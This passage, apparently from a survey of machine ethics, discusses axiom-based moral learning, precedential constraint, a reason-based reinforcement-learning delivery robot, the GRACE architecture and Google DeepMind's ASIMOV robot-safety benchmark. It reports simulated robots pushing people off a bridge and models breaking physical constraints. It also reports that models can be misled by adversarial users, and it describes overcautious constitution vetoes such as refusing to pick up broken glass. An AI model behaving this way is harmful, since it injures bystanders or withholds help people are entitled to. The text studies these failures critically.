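Olson and Forbus collected 133 descriptions of bad behaviour from earlier studies and removed duplicates, leaving 34 moral and 75 conventional cases. They reversed the evaluations to create the "Inverted World", where people must hit each other, eat with their fingers and talk back to their teachers. They trained the program on testimony from this world, with and without the axioms. To answer correctly, the program had to reject the Inverted World's view of a moral case and adopt its view of a conventional one.

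| Kind of norm | Cases | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, based on a prohibition | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Moral, based on the duty to help | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Conventional | 75 | 75 | 74 |

The axioms blocked every false lesson about a prohibition but almost none about helping. This is because if harming people is wrong, every way of harming them is wrong, but a duty to help doesn't make every way of helping a duty. So when the teachers said that one shouldn't help an injured person, the program couldn't derive anything that contradicted them. Olson and Forbus suggest replacing the duty to help with more specific duties, such as donating once a year, and having the program reason about what happens when someone doesn't help.

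The perfect score on prohibitions is less impressive given how Olson and Forbus prepared the test. They added concepts by hand where NextKB lacked one that an axiom needed. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was a moral or a conventional offence, they chose the label that matched the axioms. The test therefore shows that bad teachers can't break the link between an act and a prohibition once the program can find it, but not how often the program would find the link for acts that nobody had prepared it for. If NextKB had no fact connecting the sharing of a classmate's private photos with any kind of harm or unfairness, the program would treat a ban on sharing them as a convention, and bad teachers could reverse it.

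The teachers in this test also lied only about what is right, never about the facts. Olson and Forbus expect an agent to keep learning what counts as harm, which a bad teacher could exploit. Although the axioms stop him from teaching the agent that harming people is acceptable, he could still teach it that a slap does no harm.

An error in the fixed part is hard to correct by teaching. The program rejected only one convention, the Inverted World's rule about talking back to teachers, because it had found a connection in NextKB between talking back and harm. If a school wanted its pupils to argue, repeating this to the program would have no effect, and someone would have to find and remove the faulty connection.

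Olson and Forbus want the axioms themselves to be this firm. They write that "some acts are wrong, full stop," and that a machine should reject suicide bombing even if a whole community calls it a duty. But they acknowledge that absolute prohibitions can conflict with duties. For example, a surgeon has to cut a patient to cure him, and cutting counts as harm. They welcome such contradictions for revealing moral dilemmas, which a program might resolve by comparing degrees of harm. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) later formalized common strategies for resolving conflicts between norms. Without such a strategy, a strict prohibition on harm is a poor guide for a robot that assists in surgery.

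### Decisions that bind later decisions

Judges in common-law countries work under a different kind of limit. They can decide a new question as they think best, but they must respect how earlier courts ranked the reasons in their cases. In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), the philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty apply this practice to machines, with a robot childminder as an example. The robot builds up its norms from separate decisions by the people in charge of it, so nobody has to write down a general principle first.

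Precedential constraint, the requirement to respect earlier rankings, has a short formal definition. A situation *X* is a set of factors, each of which favours one of two outcomes. A decision consists of the situation, the outcome and a reason *R*, which is a set of factors in *X* that favour the outcome. Let *P* be any set of factors in *X* that favour the other outcome, and let *Q* be any set of factors that favour the chosen outcome and include all of *R*. The decision then establishes the priority

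*P* < *Q*

which means that *Q* outweighs *P*. A collection of decisions is inconsistent if it establishes both *P* < *Q* and *Q* < *P* for some *P* and *Q*. Someone who faces a new situation may choose an outcome only if they can give a reason for it that keeps the collection consistent.

In an invented example, nine-year-old Ida asks her childminder on three Saturdays whether she can stay up late. Two factors favour letting her (it is the weekend and she has done her homework) and two count against it (she is tired and she has a cold).

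| Saturday | Factors for | Factors against | Decision | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Weekend, homework | Tired | Her mother says yes, because it's the weekend | {tired} < {weekend} |
| Second | Weekend, homework | Tired, cold | Her father says no, because she has a cold | {weekend, homework} < {cold} |
| Third | Weekend | Tired | Her father wants to say no, because she's tired | {weekend} < {tired}, which contradicts the first |

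On the second Saturday, Ida's father refuses to let her stay up, but this doesn't contradict her mother's earlier decision to allow it. Her mother ranked the weekend above tiredness, and he ranks a cold above the weekend and the homework together. Lawyers call this distinguishing a case. On the third Saturday there is no such difference, so her mother's decision rules out his refusal. If both parents are out, the robot can work this out and let Ida stay up.

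The reason someone gives for a decision determines how widely the decision applies. If Ida's mother had said yes because it was the weekend *and* the homework was done, she would have established only that both together outweigh tiredness. Her husband could then have refused on the third Saturday, when the homework wasn't done. An ethicist using GenEth has less control over this, because the program determines how widely to generalize.

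A collection of decisions can also leave a question open. If Ida has done her homework on a school night but is tired, the first two decisions allow either answer. GenEth's search for the most general principle would often settle such a case even though no one had considered it. The childminder could instead recognize that no precedent covers the case and phone a parent.

The designers fix the list of factors, which side each one favours, and the requirement of consistency. These constraints prevent one parent from quietly reversing the other and the robot from treating two identical evenings differently. But the consistency requirement also makes bad decisions binding. If Ida's mother had once let her stay up with a fever because there was a good film on, the film would outweigh the fever from then on, whatever her father thought. The order of the decisions matters too, since whoever decides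 first restricts everyone after them. A household would need some way to overrule a precedent, as a court can.

Mistakes in the list of factors can be just as serious. If the designers had left out colds, the second Saturday would have looked the same as the first, and the robot would have had to reject the father's sensible refusal. But if the list were very long, almost every evening would differ from the earlier ones in some respect, and a parent who wanted to avoid following a precedent could usually find a factor to cite.

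Horty is now working on larger collections of norms. According to the Viennese research funder WWTF, he leads the AXAIS project with Ciabattoni and Mateis. The project aims to translate collections such as road traffic codes into a form that machines can use. As in case-based legal reasoning, the approach should make it possible to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

### A delivery robot with reasons

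In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) describe a robot, inspired by Canavotto and Horty's work, that learns from a judge's corrections. The robot is trained by rewards (reinforcement learning) and has to carry a package across a narrow bridge in a simple grid world. If it moves onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes them into the water. People also fall in by accident, and they drown unless the robot pulls them out in time.

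A robot with a reward only for deliveries would ignore all this. Its designers could add rewards for rescuing people and penalties for pushing them, but Baum and colleagues object that they would then have to put numbers on the moral quality of actions, and that the robot still couldn't justify what it did. They give it explicit rules instead, each of which links a fact to an obligation. In their example, if someone is on the bridge, the robot should wait, and if someone is drowning, it should rescue them. The robot can also rank one rule above another. Before each move, it does the following:

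1. It lists the morally relevant facts and finds the rules that apply.
2. It checks whether any single move would be compatible with all the obligations. If there is none, the rules conflict.
3. It looks for a set of rules that it can follow together and that no higher-ranked conflicting rule defeats. Horty calls this a proper scenario. If there are several, the robot picks one at random.
4. It blocks every move that is incompatible with the obligations in that scenario, and chooses the best remaining move for delivering the package.

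The filter in the last step is a shield, a device that engineers already use to keep reinforcement learners out of dangerous states.

The robot begins without any rules. When it does something wrong, a moral judge tells it which obligation it violated and the reason for that obligation. For example, if it passes a drowning person, the judge says it should have rescued them because they were drowning. The robot adds this rule if it didn't already have it, and ranks it above every rule it had been following in that scenario.

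Suppose the robot has learned both rules but has not learned how to rank them. Someone is drowning on the far side of the bridge, and someone else is in the way. The two obligations conflict, so the robot chooses at random and waits. The judge again tells it that it should have rescued the drowning person. From then on, the robot ranks rescuing above waiting and will go ahead, even if that means pushing someone off the bridge.

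The robot can learn more from this update than the judge intended. Suppose it has learned only to wait for people on the bridge. One person is on the bridge and another is drowning beside the bank where the robot is, so the robot could save the drowning person without endangering the other. It doesn't, and the judge corrects it. The robot adds the rule about rescuing and also ranks it above waiting, because the scenario it had been following included waiting. The next time the two rules conflict, it will push the person off the bridge, even though the rules didn't conflict in the case that produced this ranking. Precedential constraint would not have established this priority, because it ranks only factors that favour opposite outcomes.

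The update also has no safeguard against judges who contradict each other. If a second judge says that the robot should have waited, the robot ranks waiting above rescuing while keeping the opposite ranking from the first judge. Each rule then defeats the other, so the robot has no obligation it can act on in the dilemma. Checking each correction for consistency with the earlier ones, as precedential constraint requires, would reveal the conflict before it affected the robot's decisions. Baum and colleagues recognize that people may give inconsistent feedback and leave the problem for later work. For their first experiments, they planned to use a program as the judge.

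### What happened on the bridge

Dargasz built the first working version for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). The robot used three neural networks. One learned to deliver the package, one to rescue people, and one to predict which moves would push someone off the bridge. The judge was a short program containing the two rules, to rescue people and not to push anyone off the bridge, with the first always ranked above the second. After 100 rounds of the judge's corrections, the robot had learned the same rules and ranking.

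She then ran the robot 1,000 times on a seven-by-seven grid. For comparison, she trained another robot using Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method. This method combines the rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing into a single number, with enough weight on the moral rewards to put them first.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Robot with reasons | Robot with combined rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
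| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The robot with combined rewards had fewer victims because it had learned how long people took to drown in this simulation, so it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where someone was going to fall in, and it waited there for this to happen before it delivered the package. It carried out more rescues because the other robot had often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

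The robot with reasons pushed someone into the water in all 44 runs where its rules conflicted. Dargasz argues that the ranking was still reasonable, because she assumed that the judge didn't know how long a person could stay afloat or whether a collision would push anyone in. A robot that exploits the exact timing of one simulation may also fail elsewhere. These points are fair, but the robot that used the timing saved everyone without pushing anybody. A human judge who watched both robots would probably want to change the ranking.

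In a further test, Dargasz left the timing to chance and started every run in the dilemma. A collision now pushed someone in half the time. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot made 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed 456 people. At 30%, it made 413 rescues and pushed 450. The robot behaved the same way in both tests because its rules contain no probabilities. Dargasz sees an advantage in this, because a trivial change in the odds can't suddenly reverse the robot's priorities. But a large change can't either, and she compares this problem to the familiar criticism that following strict moral rules can end in catastrophe. The tests don't show whether waiting would have saved more people, because she didn't run the other robot in them. Its training method works only when nothing is left to chance.

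The judge's corrections also couldn't fix every mistake, because they changed only the robot's rules. The networks had learned how to follow those rules from separate rewards. The judge thought that not pushing people meant staying off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the network had learned only to avoid colliding with people, so the robot walked right up to them. The judge also wanted the robot to rescue the person who had fallen in first, and it went to the nearest person instead. The judge objected in both cases, but the robot ignored the objections because it already had the rules in question.

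This gap became dangerous when Dargasz changed the surroundings. She trained a robot in a world with two bridges, where someone always stood on the left one, and then moved that person to the right one. The robot pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 runs. It detected no moral conflict because the network meant to warn of collisions had been trained without anyone on the right bridge. Retraining that network ended the pushing, but the robot then delivered only 586 of 1,000 packages because it kept trying to use a route that was now closed to it. It delivered all 1,000 after Dargasz also retrained the delivery network.

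The robot with combined rewards also did badly in the changed world. It pushed 195 people, delivered only 477 packages, and needed new weights and complete retraining. Its method also scaled poorly. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges, calculating the weights took longer than the two-hour limit, whereas the robot with reasons made 568 rescues in the 577 runs where someone was in the water.

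### Correcting a therapy assistant

The same group has since extended the design to other kinds of agent, including language models. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into three modules. A moral module uses rules and rankings to work out which kinds of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses an action. The third module, a guard, checks the action before the agent carries it out. The judge is now a "Moral Advisor", who could be a user, a committee of experts or a set of agreed norms.

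Their example is an AI therapist, although they stress that they aren't recommending such a product. It starts with a rule to protect sensitive data and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Since the patient's location is sensitive, the moral module permits only protecting it, so the AI therapist does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above protecting data.

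Suppose the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. No correction has ranked reporting a risk against following a patient's wishes, so the moral module permits either. GRACE then leaves the choice to the original agent, which can estimate how serious the danger is and whether help would arrive in time. This is better than choosing at random, as the delivery robot would, but it means that the part of the system nobody can inspect makes one of the hardest moral decisions in the example. The rules also don't cover whether the patient's wish is autonomous, which was the main thing MedEthEx's users had to judge.

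GRACE addresses the problem with Dargasz's corrections by sending each correction to the module at fault. When the advisor objects to an action, the moral module checks whether it permitted the wrong kind of action or whether the other modules exceeded the limits it set. If Dargasz's robot had worked this way, the judge's complaint about walking up to people on the bridge could have gone to the network responsible. Jahn and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the complete system. They mention two trial implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and plan studies with human overseers.

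### When the judge is wrong

In these designs, a judge can do harm without malice. Baum and colleagues' robot starts with no moral rules and gets feedback from the judge only when the judge notices a violation. The shield only prevents the delivery from overriding obligations the robot has already learned, so if the judge never notices a violation, the shield blocks nothing and the robot carries its package past everyone in the water.

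Like the childminder's list of factors, the designers' list of facts and obligations limits what a good judge can teach. A judge who wanted the robot to wait only when the drowning person was a strong swimmer couldn't explain this to a robot that had no way to represent how well people swim.

Dargasz doesn't think just anyone should judge. She worries that training a robot on public opinion would commit its makers to moral relativism without their realizing it. She suggests involving ethicists and giving the robot some initial reasons and rankings that many ethical theories support. However, the update would give these no special protection, so a careless judge could later add a bad rule and rank it above any of them. The designers could lock the initial rankings, as Olson and Forbus locked their axioms, but then a judge couldn't correct a mistake in them. For example, if Dargasz had locked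 the ranking of rescuing above not pushing, even a judge who had watched the other robot wait for the bridge to clear couldn't have changed it.

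## Robot rules generated from collected examples of harm

Most of the systems so far learn from cases that people wrote or picked one at a time. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used language and image models to generate about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions to robots. They also had a model write rules to prevent harm in such situations.

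A list of these rules is called a constitution. It is written in ordinary language, and the language model that controls the robot uses it to choose the robot's actions. The idea comes from Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles.

Robot safety research used to deal mainly with collisions and other hazards close to the machine. But a robot can also harm a toddler by handing them a cup of scalding coffee. Researchers call preventing such harm semantic safety, and it requires knowing what coffee is and what toddlers do with cups. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on Google DeepMind's robot models, describes the constraints involved as innumerable and a matter of common sense. An ethicist could not enter them all into GenEth one case at a time.

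### From a picture to a rule

Sermanet and colleagues start from two kinds of real material, pictures of everyday scenes and hospital reports of injuries. Models then do most of the work:

1. A model turns the material into an undesirable situation. With a picture, this can mean adding something dangerous to the scene. With an injury report, it means describing circumstances that could lead to such an injury.
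2. A model writes a rule that would prevent the harm.
3. A model merges rules that overlap, which makes the list shorter and more general.
4. A model looks for situations in which a rule would give a bad result, and amends the rule to allow for them.

In an invented example, a picture shows a kettle on a kitchen worktop. The model adds a small child reaching for the handle and writes the rule "Keep hot liquids away from children." A second picture has led to the rule "Keep knives away from children." The model merges the two into "Keep objects that could injure children out of their reach." This rule also covers bleach and scissors, which neither picture showed, but it is too broad because it covers scooters as well. When the model looks for exceptions, it comes up with a girl who wants to ride her scooter while her father watches. It then amends the rule to "Keep objects that could injure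 children out of their reach, unless an adult is supervising."

The amending step partly serves the purpose that contradictions served in GenEth, but the model, rather than an ethicist, supplies both the objection and the amendment. If the model never generates the case of a fourteen-year-old cooking dinner while her parents are out, the rule won't be amended to allow it, and the robot will take away her knife.

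Rewriting a rule can also stop it from covering the case it came from. Suppose that in the first picture, the child's grandfather was standing at the other end of the kitchen, reading the paper. The amended rule may then no longer protect the child from the kettle. An ILP program would reject a rule that failed to cover one of its own positive cases, but a language model's rewrite isn't guaranteed to cover them, so somebody would have to test the new rule on the old situations.

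Sermanet and colleagues compared constitutions of different lengths to study the trade-off between general and specific rules. A short constitution is easier for a person to check, but it leaves more to the model that applies it. A long one may keep specific rules, such as a rule about kettles, but contain hundreds of others that nobody reads.

People can check the results by reading the rules, which are in plain language and can be changed, and by judging the test cases that show how well a constitution works. Reading is less of a safeguard than it was with the Andersons' principles, though. Anyone who knows the scores can work out what a lower bound of +3 requires. Whether the grandfather counts as supervising under the amended kitchen rule depends on how the robot's model interprets the word, so people can't work it out from the rule alone.

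### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

Sermanet and colleagues released their situations and instructions as the ASIMOV Benchmark, named after the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. A typical question presents a situation and an instruction, and the model must answer whether following the instruction would be desirable.

One part of the benchmark uses situations generated from real scenes, another uses situations based on the injury reports, and people made a third by hand. According to *asimov multimodal manual val*, an entry in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, they took the pictures and wrote a context and an instruction for each, so that the question could not be answered from the text alone. "Pour this into the glass", for example, is harmless if the bottle contains water and dangerous if it contains drain cleaner.

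The alignment rate is the share of a model's answers that match reference judgements made by people, though not by a panel of ethicists. The team's best generated constitution reached 84.3%, which was higher than human-written constitutions or no constitution scored on the same kind of test.

The 84.3% is an average of two conditions, a normal one and an adversarial one meant to push the model toward bad answers. If the two count equally, a model that scored 100% in the normal condition and 68.6% in the adversarial one would get the same average as a model that scored 84.3% in both. A buyer would want to see both scores, because the first model would do very well in a quiet household but could easily be misled by a malicious visitor, while the second would make mistakes in either situation.

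An alignment rate of 84.3% also means that the model and the human judges disagreed on roughly one answer in six. This is not the rate at which a robot would do something dangerous, because the benchmark concentrates on hazardous situations and some of the errors must be refusals of harmless requests. But a household robot might face dozens of such hazardous situations a week, for example whenever a child is in the kitchen.

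The comparison is a little unfair to the human-written rules. The generated constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues tested on robot questions came only from the pictures, and part of the benchmark consists of pictures that went through a similar process, so the generated rules were likely to cover the hazards that this process tends to produce. The questions based on injury reports test generalization better, since none of these rules came from an injury report. The 84.3% is also the best result among many constitutions, and choosing the best one after seeing the scores usually overstates its performance slightly.

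Even so, the result is evidence against the assumption that a careful person will write better rules than a machine that collects them from examples. People tend to start from principles such as not harming anyone, which are correct but give a robot little help in noticing that a bottle contains drain cleaner. A rule that began as a picture of a particular accident is more likely to mention what to look for.

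### Harder questions in the second version

The same group's second version, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared in September 2025 and has three parts. In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether models understand, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift. They base the questions on injury reports and robots' operating limits. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, this version covers rare injuries better than the first.

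| Part | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Injury | Whether a model recognizes a physical risk, how severe it is, and what an action would lead to |
| Constraints | Whether a model keeps to the safety instructions for a particular robot body, such as limits on force and reach |
| Video | Whether a model notices a danger as it develops |

One question in the first part describes a scenario and has the model pick the most likely of several injuries. This tests factual prediction, so a model could answer perfectly without giving any weight to avoiding the injury. The prediction still matters, because a robot can't apply a rule against scalding people if it doesn't foresee that an action will scald someone. Olson and Forbus's axioms also depended on foreseeing harm.

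For the third part, the team used Veo, Google's video generator, to make realistic videos of accidents about to happen, which would be unsafe to stage. TensorFlow lists 287 of these videos in the validation set.

The models did badly when they had to combine these skills. *ARC* (2026), a paper that proposes a way of governing deployed robots, summarizes the main finding: every major model broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to reason about the robot's body, physics and what it saw at the same time. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. All three date from 2025 and have since had several successors, so the figure is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. It does show that a model can discuss safety fluently in general and still break a limit specific to one robot, such as a two-kilogram maximum load for its arm.

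*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the paper on ASIMOV-2.0, also reports a gap between models' performance on written descriptions and on other kinds of input. This gap limits what a constitution can do, because a model can only apply "keep hot liquids away from children" if it has detected the steam and the child.

The paper reports its best results on the constraints after post-training, in which the team trained a model further to think before it answered. Post-training changes the model itself, whereas a constitution changes only the text the model reads. This may work better, but it gives up the main attraction of a constitution, which is that a person can read the rules the robot is supposed to follow and cross out a bad one. Training on narrow examples can also change a language model's behaviour in unintended ways.

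The paper expresses hope that progress on these gaps will eventually let AI systems meet industrial standards such as IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by reliability. A safety function that is needed only occasionally must fail less than one time in ten at the lowest grade and less than one time in ten thousand at the highest. Benchmark questions aren't a random sample of the moments when a robot needs its safety function, so a violation rate of 30% can't be compared directly with these limits. But the difference is large enough that nobody should treat a language model with a list of rules as a safety device in the engineering sense.

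### The rules on physical robots

Sermanet and colleagues also showed that a robot could use a constitution as a veto, which is the simplest use of such rules. The robot's model compares a possible action with the list and refuses if the action breaks a rule. Unlike the Andersons' ranking of all possible actions, a veto does not check whether refusing is also the wrong choice. If a robot drops a glass in the kitchen and refuses to touch the pieces because they are sharp, someone may step on them.

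Google DeepMind combines written rules with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes several layers: reasoning about the meaning of a situation, respectful conversation with people, thinking about safety before acting, and physical systems such as collision avoidance that take over when necessary. The developers also follow international safety standards. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* groups its safeguards into semantic, physical and operational ones, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up.

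This comparison is more reassuring for some harms than for others. If the model misjudges how close a resident is, collision avoidance can still stop the arm. But if the robot gives her another resident's tablets, gently and at a safe distance, force limits and collision sensors won't detect the mistake. The only backup to the semantic layer is then the operational layer, such as a nurse who checks the tray. Most of the systems in earlier sections were designed to prevent this kind of mistake.

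According to *ARC*, the main evaluations of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, include a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* calls this necessary but insufficient, because passing a test of a model doesn't certify the whole robot or settle what it may do at a particular site. The paper proposes two layers of its own to fill these gaps, so its criticism isn't disinterested, but the point about sites is sound. For example, it might be right for a robot to open a medicine cupboard in a pharmacy but wrong in a care home. Injury reports don't contain the answer, and the people who run the building have to decide.

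Tests on text, pictures and video also leave out what happens once a robot starts to move. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, notes that older benchmarks mostly judged whether a model's written answer was safe. In a robot, a bad instruction can pass from the plan down to the motors. Simulations can include movement, but if the experimenter resets the scene after each attempt, the test doesn't show whether a robot that knocked over a pan of hot oil in a real kitchen could deal with the spill.

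### Who chooses the cases now

MedEthEx learned from four cases and METHAD from 69. With half a million situations, the ASIMOV Benchmark can include far more of the ordinary accidents that an ethicist wouldn't think of. It also didn't require people to agree on a list of duties first. But people still selected the cases through their choice of data sources, prompts, and the model that does the writing.

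*Gemini Robotics 1.5* cites NEISS, the system through which the United States consumer-safety regulator collects hospital emergency department reports on injuries involving products, for the injuries in the second version. NEISS is an excellent record of injuries such as falls from ladders, but it contains nothing about harms that wouldn't send someone to an emergency department, such as a robot filming a resident in the bath or deceiving one into taking a sedative. Injury reports also don't show how many people used a ladder safely, so a model that sees only the falls could easily write a rule that is too strict.

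Reports of harm also tend to show only one side of the conflict between safety and autonomy. MedEthEx's training cases included refusals that should be respected, but nobody files a hospital report when a carer hides the kettle from an 85-year-old who has always made her own tea. The amending step can add her as an exception, but the model then generates her case instead of taking it from a real report. For rules that respected autonomy as much as safety, Google DeepMind would need to collect complaints from people who had been overprotected. Such complaints exist, for example in care-home inspections, but they would be harder to collect and classify than reports of broken wrists.

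The second choice is the wording of the prompts. An injury report records that a man was hurt, but not whether anyone acted wrongly or what a robot should have done. A prompt for a rule to prevent the injury assumes that preventing it justifies limiting the man's freedom to some extent. A prompt about what the man would have wanted from a robot might lead to a different rule from the same report.

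The model makes the third choice, which is the hardest to examine. It decides which danger to add to a picture, which rule follows from it and which exceptions deserve an amendment. If the model overlooks a danger, that danger will be missing from both the rules and the generated test questions, so the alignment rate will still look fine. The human judges can correct wrong answers only to questions that were generated. The pictures that people took themselves and the injury reports give some protection, because real accidents don't depend on what a model would predict.

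An ethicist's set of six driving cases also has gaps, as the mild speeder showed. These gaps are easier to find, because a critic can read all six cases in a few minutes and ask her why she left something out. With half a million situations, a critic has to search for a gap and must already suspect what is missing.

### What people still fix from above

These robots are still partly designed from the top down, even though their rules are generated from examples. Engineers set the limits on force and reach for each body, and standards committees decide much of what a safe machine has to do. The developers also decide that the robot should use a constitution, that each rule should be a sentence in ordinary language, and that the purpose is to prevent injury. Their company trained the language model, which had already absorbed many moral opinions from its training before it was given the first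 picture.

Some of these limits are firmer than others. A motor controller that caps a gripper's force does so regardless of the language model's output. A constitution can't guarantee compliance, because the model may misread a rule, overlook it, or make an exception when a user argues for one. A household could lock the constitution's text, as Olson and Forbus locked their axioms, but a visitor could still persuade the robot that the child by the kettle is an adult.

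## Is the learned principle fixed in advance?

In every system so far, people chose something beforehand, whether cases, scores, axioms or prompts. A sceptic might say that such a program learns nothing, because it only restates more neatly a principle that the ethicists had already put in. The Andersons say that their programs discovered principles. Both claims can be true, because "fixed in advance" can mean several things.

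### Determined, intended or foreseeable

A principle is determined if it follows from the inputs and the algorithm, so anyone who runs the same program on the same cases will get it. It is intended if the ethicists had it in mind when they chose the cases. It is foreseeable if they could have predicted what the program would learn.

A result can be determined in advance without anyone foreseeing it. The product of 7,919 and 6,841 is determined, but hardly anyone who writes down those two numbers has 54,173,879 in mind, though they could work it out with a pencil in a few minutes. Foreseeing what an ILP program will learn takes more than time, because an ethicist also has to know how the program searches.

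Designers can also intend a system to learn a principle without ensuring that it will. The group behind the customer-service chatbot wanted it to learn that manipulating people's emotions is wrong, but the trainer's labels made that impossible. METHAD's genetic algorithm gives somewhat different weights each time it runs, so the cases alone don't determine what METHAD learns.

Any program without a random element produces a determined result, so knowing that the learned principle was determined doesn't help much in deciding whether it was new or who is to blame for it. A claim of discovery depends on whether the ethicists intended the principle, and blame depends on whether they could have foreseen it.

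### One case, two rules

GenEth's driving cases show how a principle can be determined without anyone intending it. The calculations here use only the scores and rules published by Anderson and Anderson, who did not do these calculations themselves.

Suppose an ethicist has entered only Case 3, in which a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital and the car should leave him in control. Leaving him in control is better than taking over by 2 for autonomy and by 2 for preventing harm, and worse by 2 for speed. The learned rule could be that an action is preferable if its autonomy differential is at least −1, or it could be that an action is preferable if its harm differential is at least −1. Either rule covers leaving him in control and excludes taking over.

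The two rules disagree about Case 6, in which a person is in front of the car and the driver hasn't braked.

| Rule that fits Case 3 | Leaving the driver in control in Case 6 | Taking over in Case 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy differential at least −1 | +2, satisfies the rule | −2, fails | The driver stays in control |
| Harm differential at least −1 | −2, fails | +2, satisfies the rule | The car takes over |

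In Case 3, autonomy and the prevention of harm favour the same action, so a rule based on either duty fits the verdict. With that case alone, the choice between the rules depends on which duty the program tries first. The duties conflict in Case 6, and adding that case excludes the autonomy rule. The person who adds it therefore settles a question that the first ethicist's verdict left open, even if both of them would have said the same about the pedestrian.

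This also happens with more than one case. After Cases 1 to 4, GenEth had learned that an action is preferable if it satisfies any one of three clauses:

- The lane differential is at least +1.
- The collision differential is at least +1.
- The lane and autonomy differentials are at least −1, and the harm differential is at least −3.

In Case 6, leaving the driver in control satisfies the last clause, because its harm differential is only −2. Taking over satisfies none of the clauses, so at this stage the car would have let an inattentive driver run somebody over.

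Presumably no ethicist intended this, and the four cases don't require it. The same cases also fit a rule whose second clause requires a harm differential of at least +1 instead of a collision differential, and whose last clause allows a harm differential as low as −1. Under that rule, the car takes over in Case 6. The two rules differ because of Case 4, in which taking over prevents both damage to a vehicle and harm to people. GenEth's search attributed the verdict to the damage, which an ethicist could have foreseen only by following the search step by step.

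### Where people shape the outcome

The ethicist's list of features limits what GenEth can learn, but she would notice some omissions. If she had never mentioned harm to people, Case 6 would have had the same differentials as Case 1, in which the driver steers round an object into a clear lane. In both, leaving the driver in control would be better by 2 for autonomy and equal on everything else. The verdicts are opposite, so no rule could have fitted both cases, and she would have had to look for what was missing. She would get no such warning about a feature that none of the cases needed. For example, the list doesn't include how well the car's own sensors are working, so under the principle, snow on the cameras can't count as a reason to leave the driver in control.

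The scores matter too, and some depend on factual assumptions. In Case 1, both actions score −1 for staying in lane, apparently because the car would also change lanes if it took over. If it would instead brake and stay in its lane, taking over would score +1, and leaving the driver in control would be worse by 2 for staying in lane and better by 2 for autonomy. Those are the same differentials as for leaving the driver in control in Case 2, where he is drifting about and the car should take over. To resolve the contradiction, the ethicist would probably have needed a sixth feature, such as having a good reason to leave the lane, so the assumption about how the car steers helped keep the list of duties at five.

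A different verdict can change clauses that seem to have little to do with the case. If the ethicist had said that the car should stop the driver in Case 3, the clause about speeding would not have needed its exception for saving a life. Preventing harm would also not have been a sufficient reason, because leaving that driver in control prevents harm but would have been the wrong choice.

These decisions, the choice of cases and the way the program searches together determine the principle. What the principle recommends also depends on how someone or something scores each new situation. *Mental time-travel, semantic flexibility, and A.I. ethics* (2023) argues that existing approaches to programming ethical AI interpret moral requirements too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably, and uses GenEth to illustrate the problem. If "harm" covers only physical injury, for example, a passenger's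 terror won't count, but if it covers any distress, the driver's annoyance when the car takes over the driving will count too. According to the paper, people settle such questions, which a lower bound of +1 leaves open, by imagining different pasts and futures.

### What the Andersons mean by discovery

In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Anderson and Anderson say that the rule MedEthEx learned was "clearly implicit" in the ethicists' judgements but that nobody had stated it before. In the terms used here, the rule was determined but not intended, so it can be both implicit and a discovery.

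The program made a modest discovery, a rule that the ethicists accepted but might not have thought to write down. The verdicts came from Buchanan and Brock's book, which defends a sliding scale on which the more a patient stands to lose by a decision, the more capable of making it he has to be. A reader of the book could have foreseen a rule that requires closer examination of refusals when the stakes are higher. The more surprising part is that slight harm justifies a challenge but a slight loss of benefit doesn't, which the four training cases had left open.

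Anderson and Anderson also claim that GenEth has no prior knowledge of the features, degrees or duties in a domain. This is true of the program, and it answers the complaint that its designers had slipped in their favourite duties. But the duties come from the ethicist who uses the program, and she has plenty of prior knowledge.

In 2009 the Andersons had planned to start with a commitment to at least one duty, and they hoped the cases would show how many there were. A single duty would have been absolute, while finding two or more would have established that ethics involves several prima facie duties that people have to weigh.

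It would not have established this, because the result depends on who enters the cases. A utilitarian could describe every dilemma by one feature, the net good an action does, and widen the scale whenever she needed finer distinctions. The right action would always have the higher score, so GenEth would never find a contradiction that required a second duty. A follower of Ross who entered the same dilemmas would end up with several duties. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson acknowledges that utilitarians might regard net good as the only relevant feature. He defends a longer list because it makes the reasoning behind a decision clearer, which is a good reason to prefer one but doesn't show that the utilitarian is wrong.

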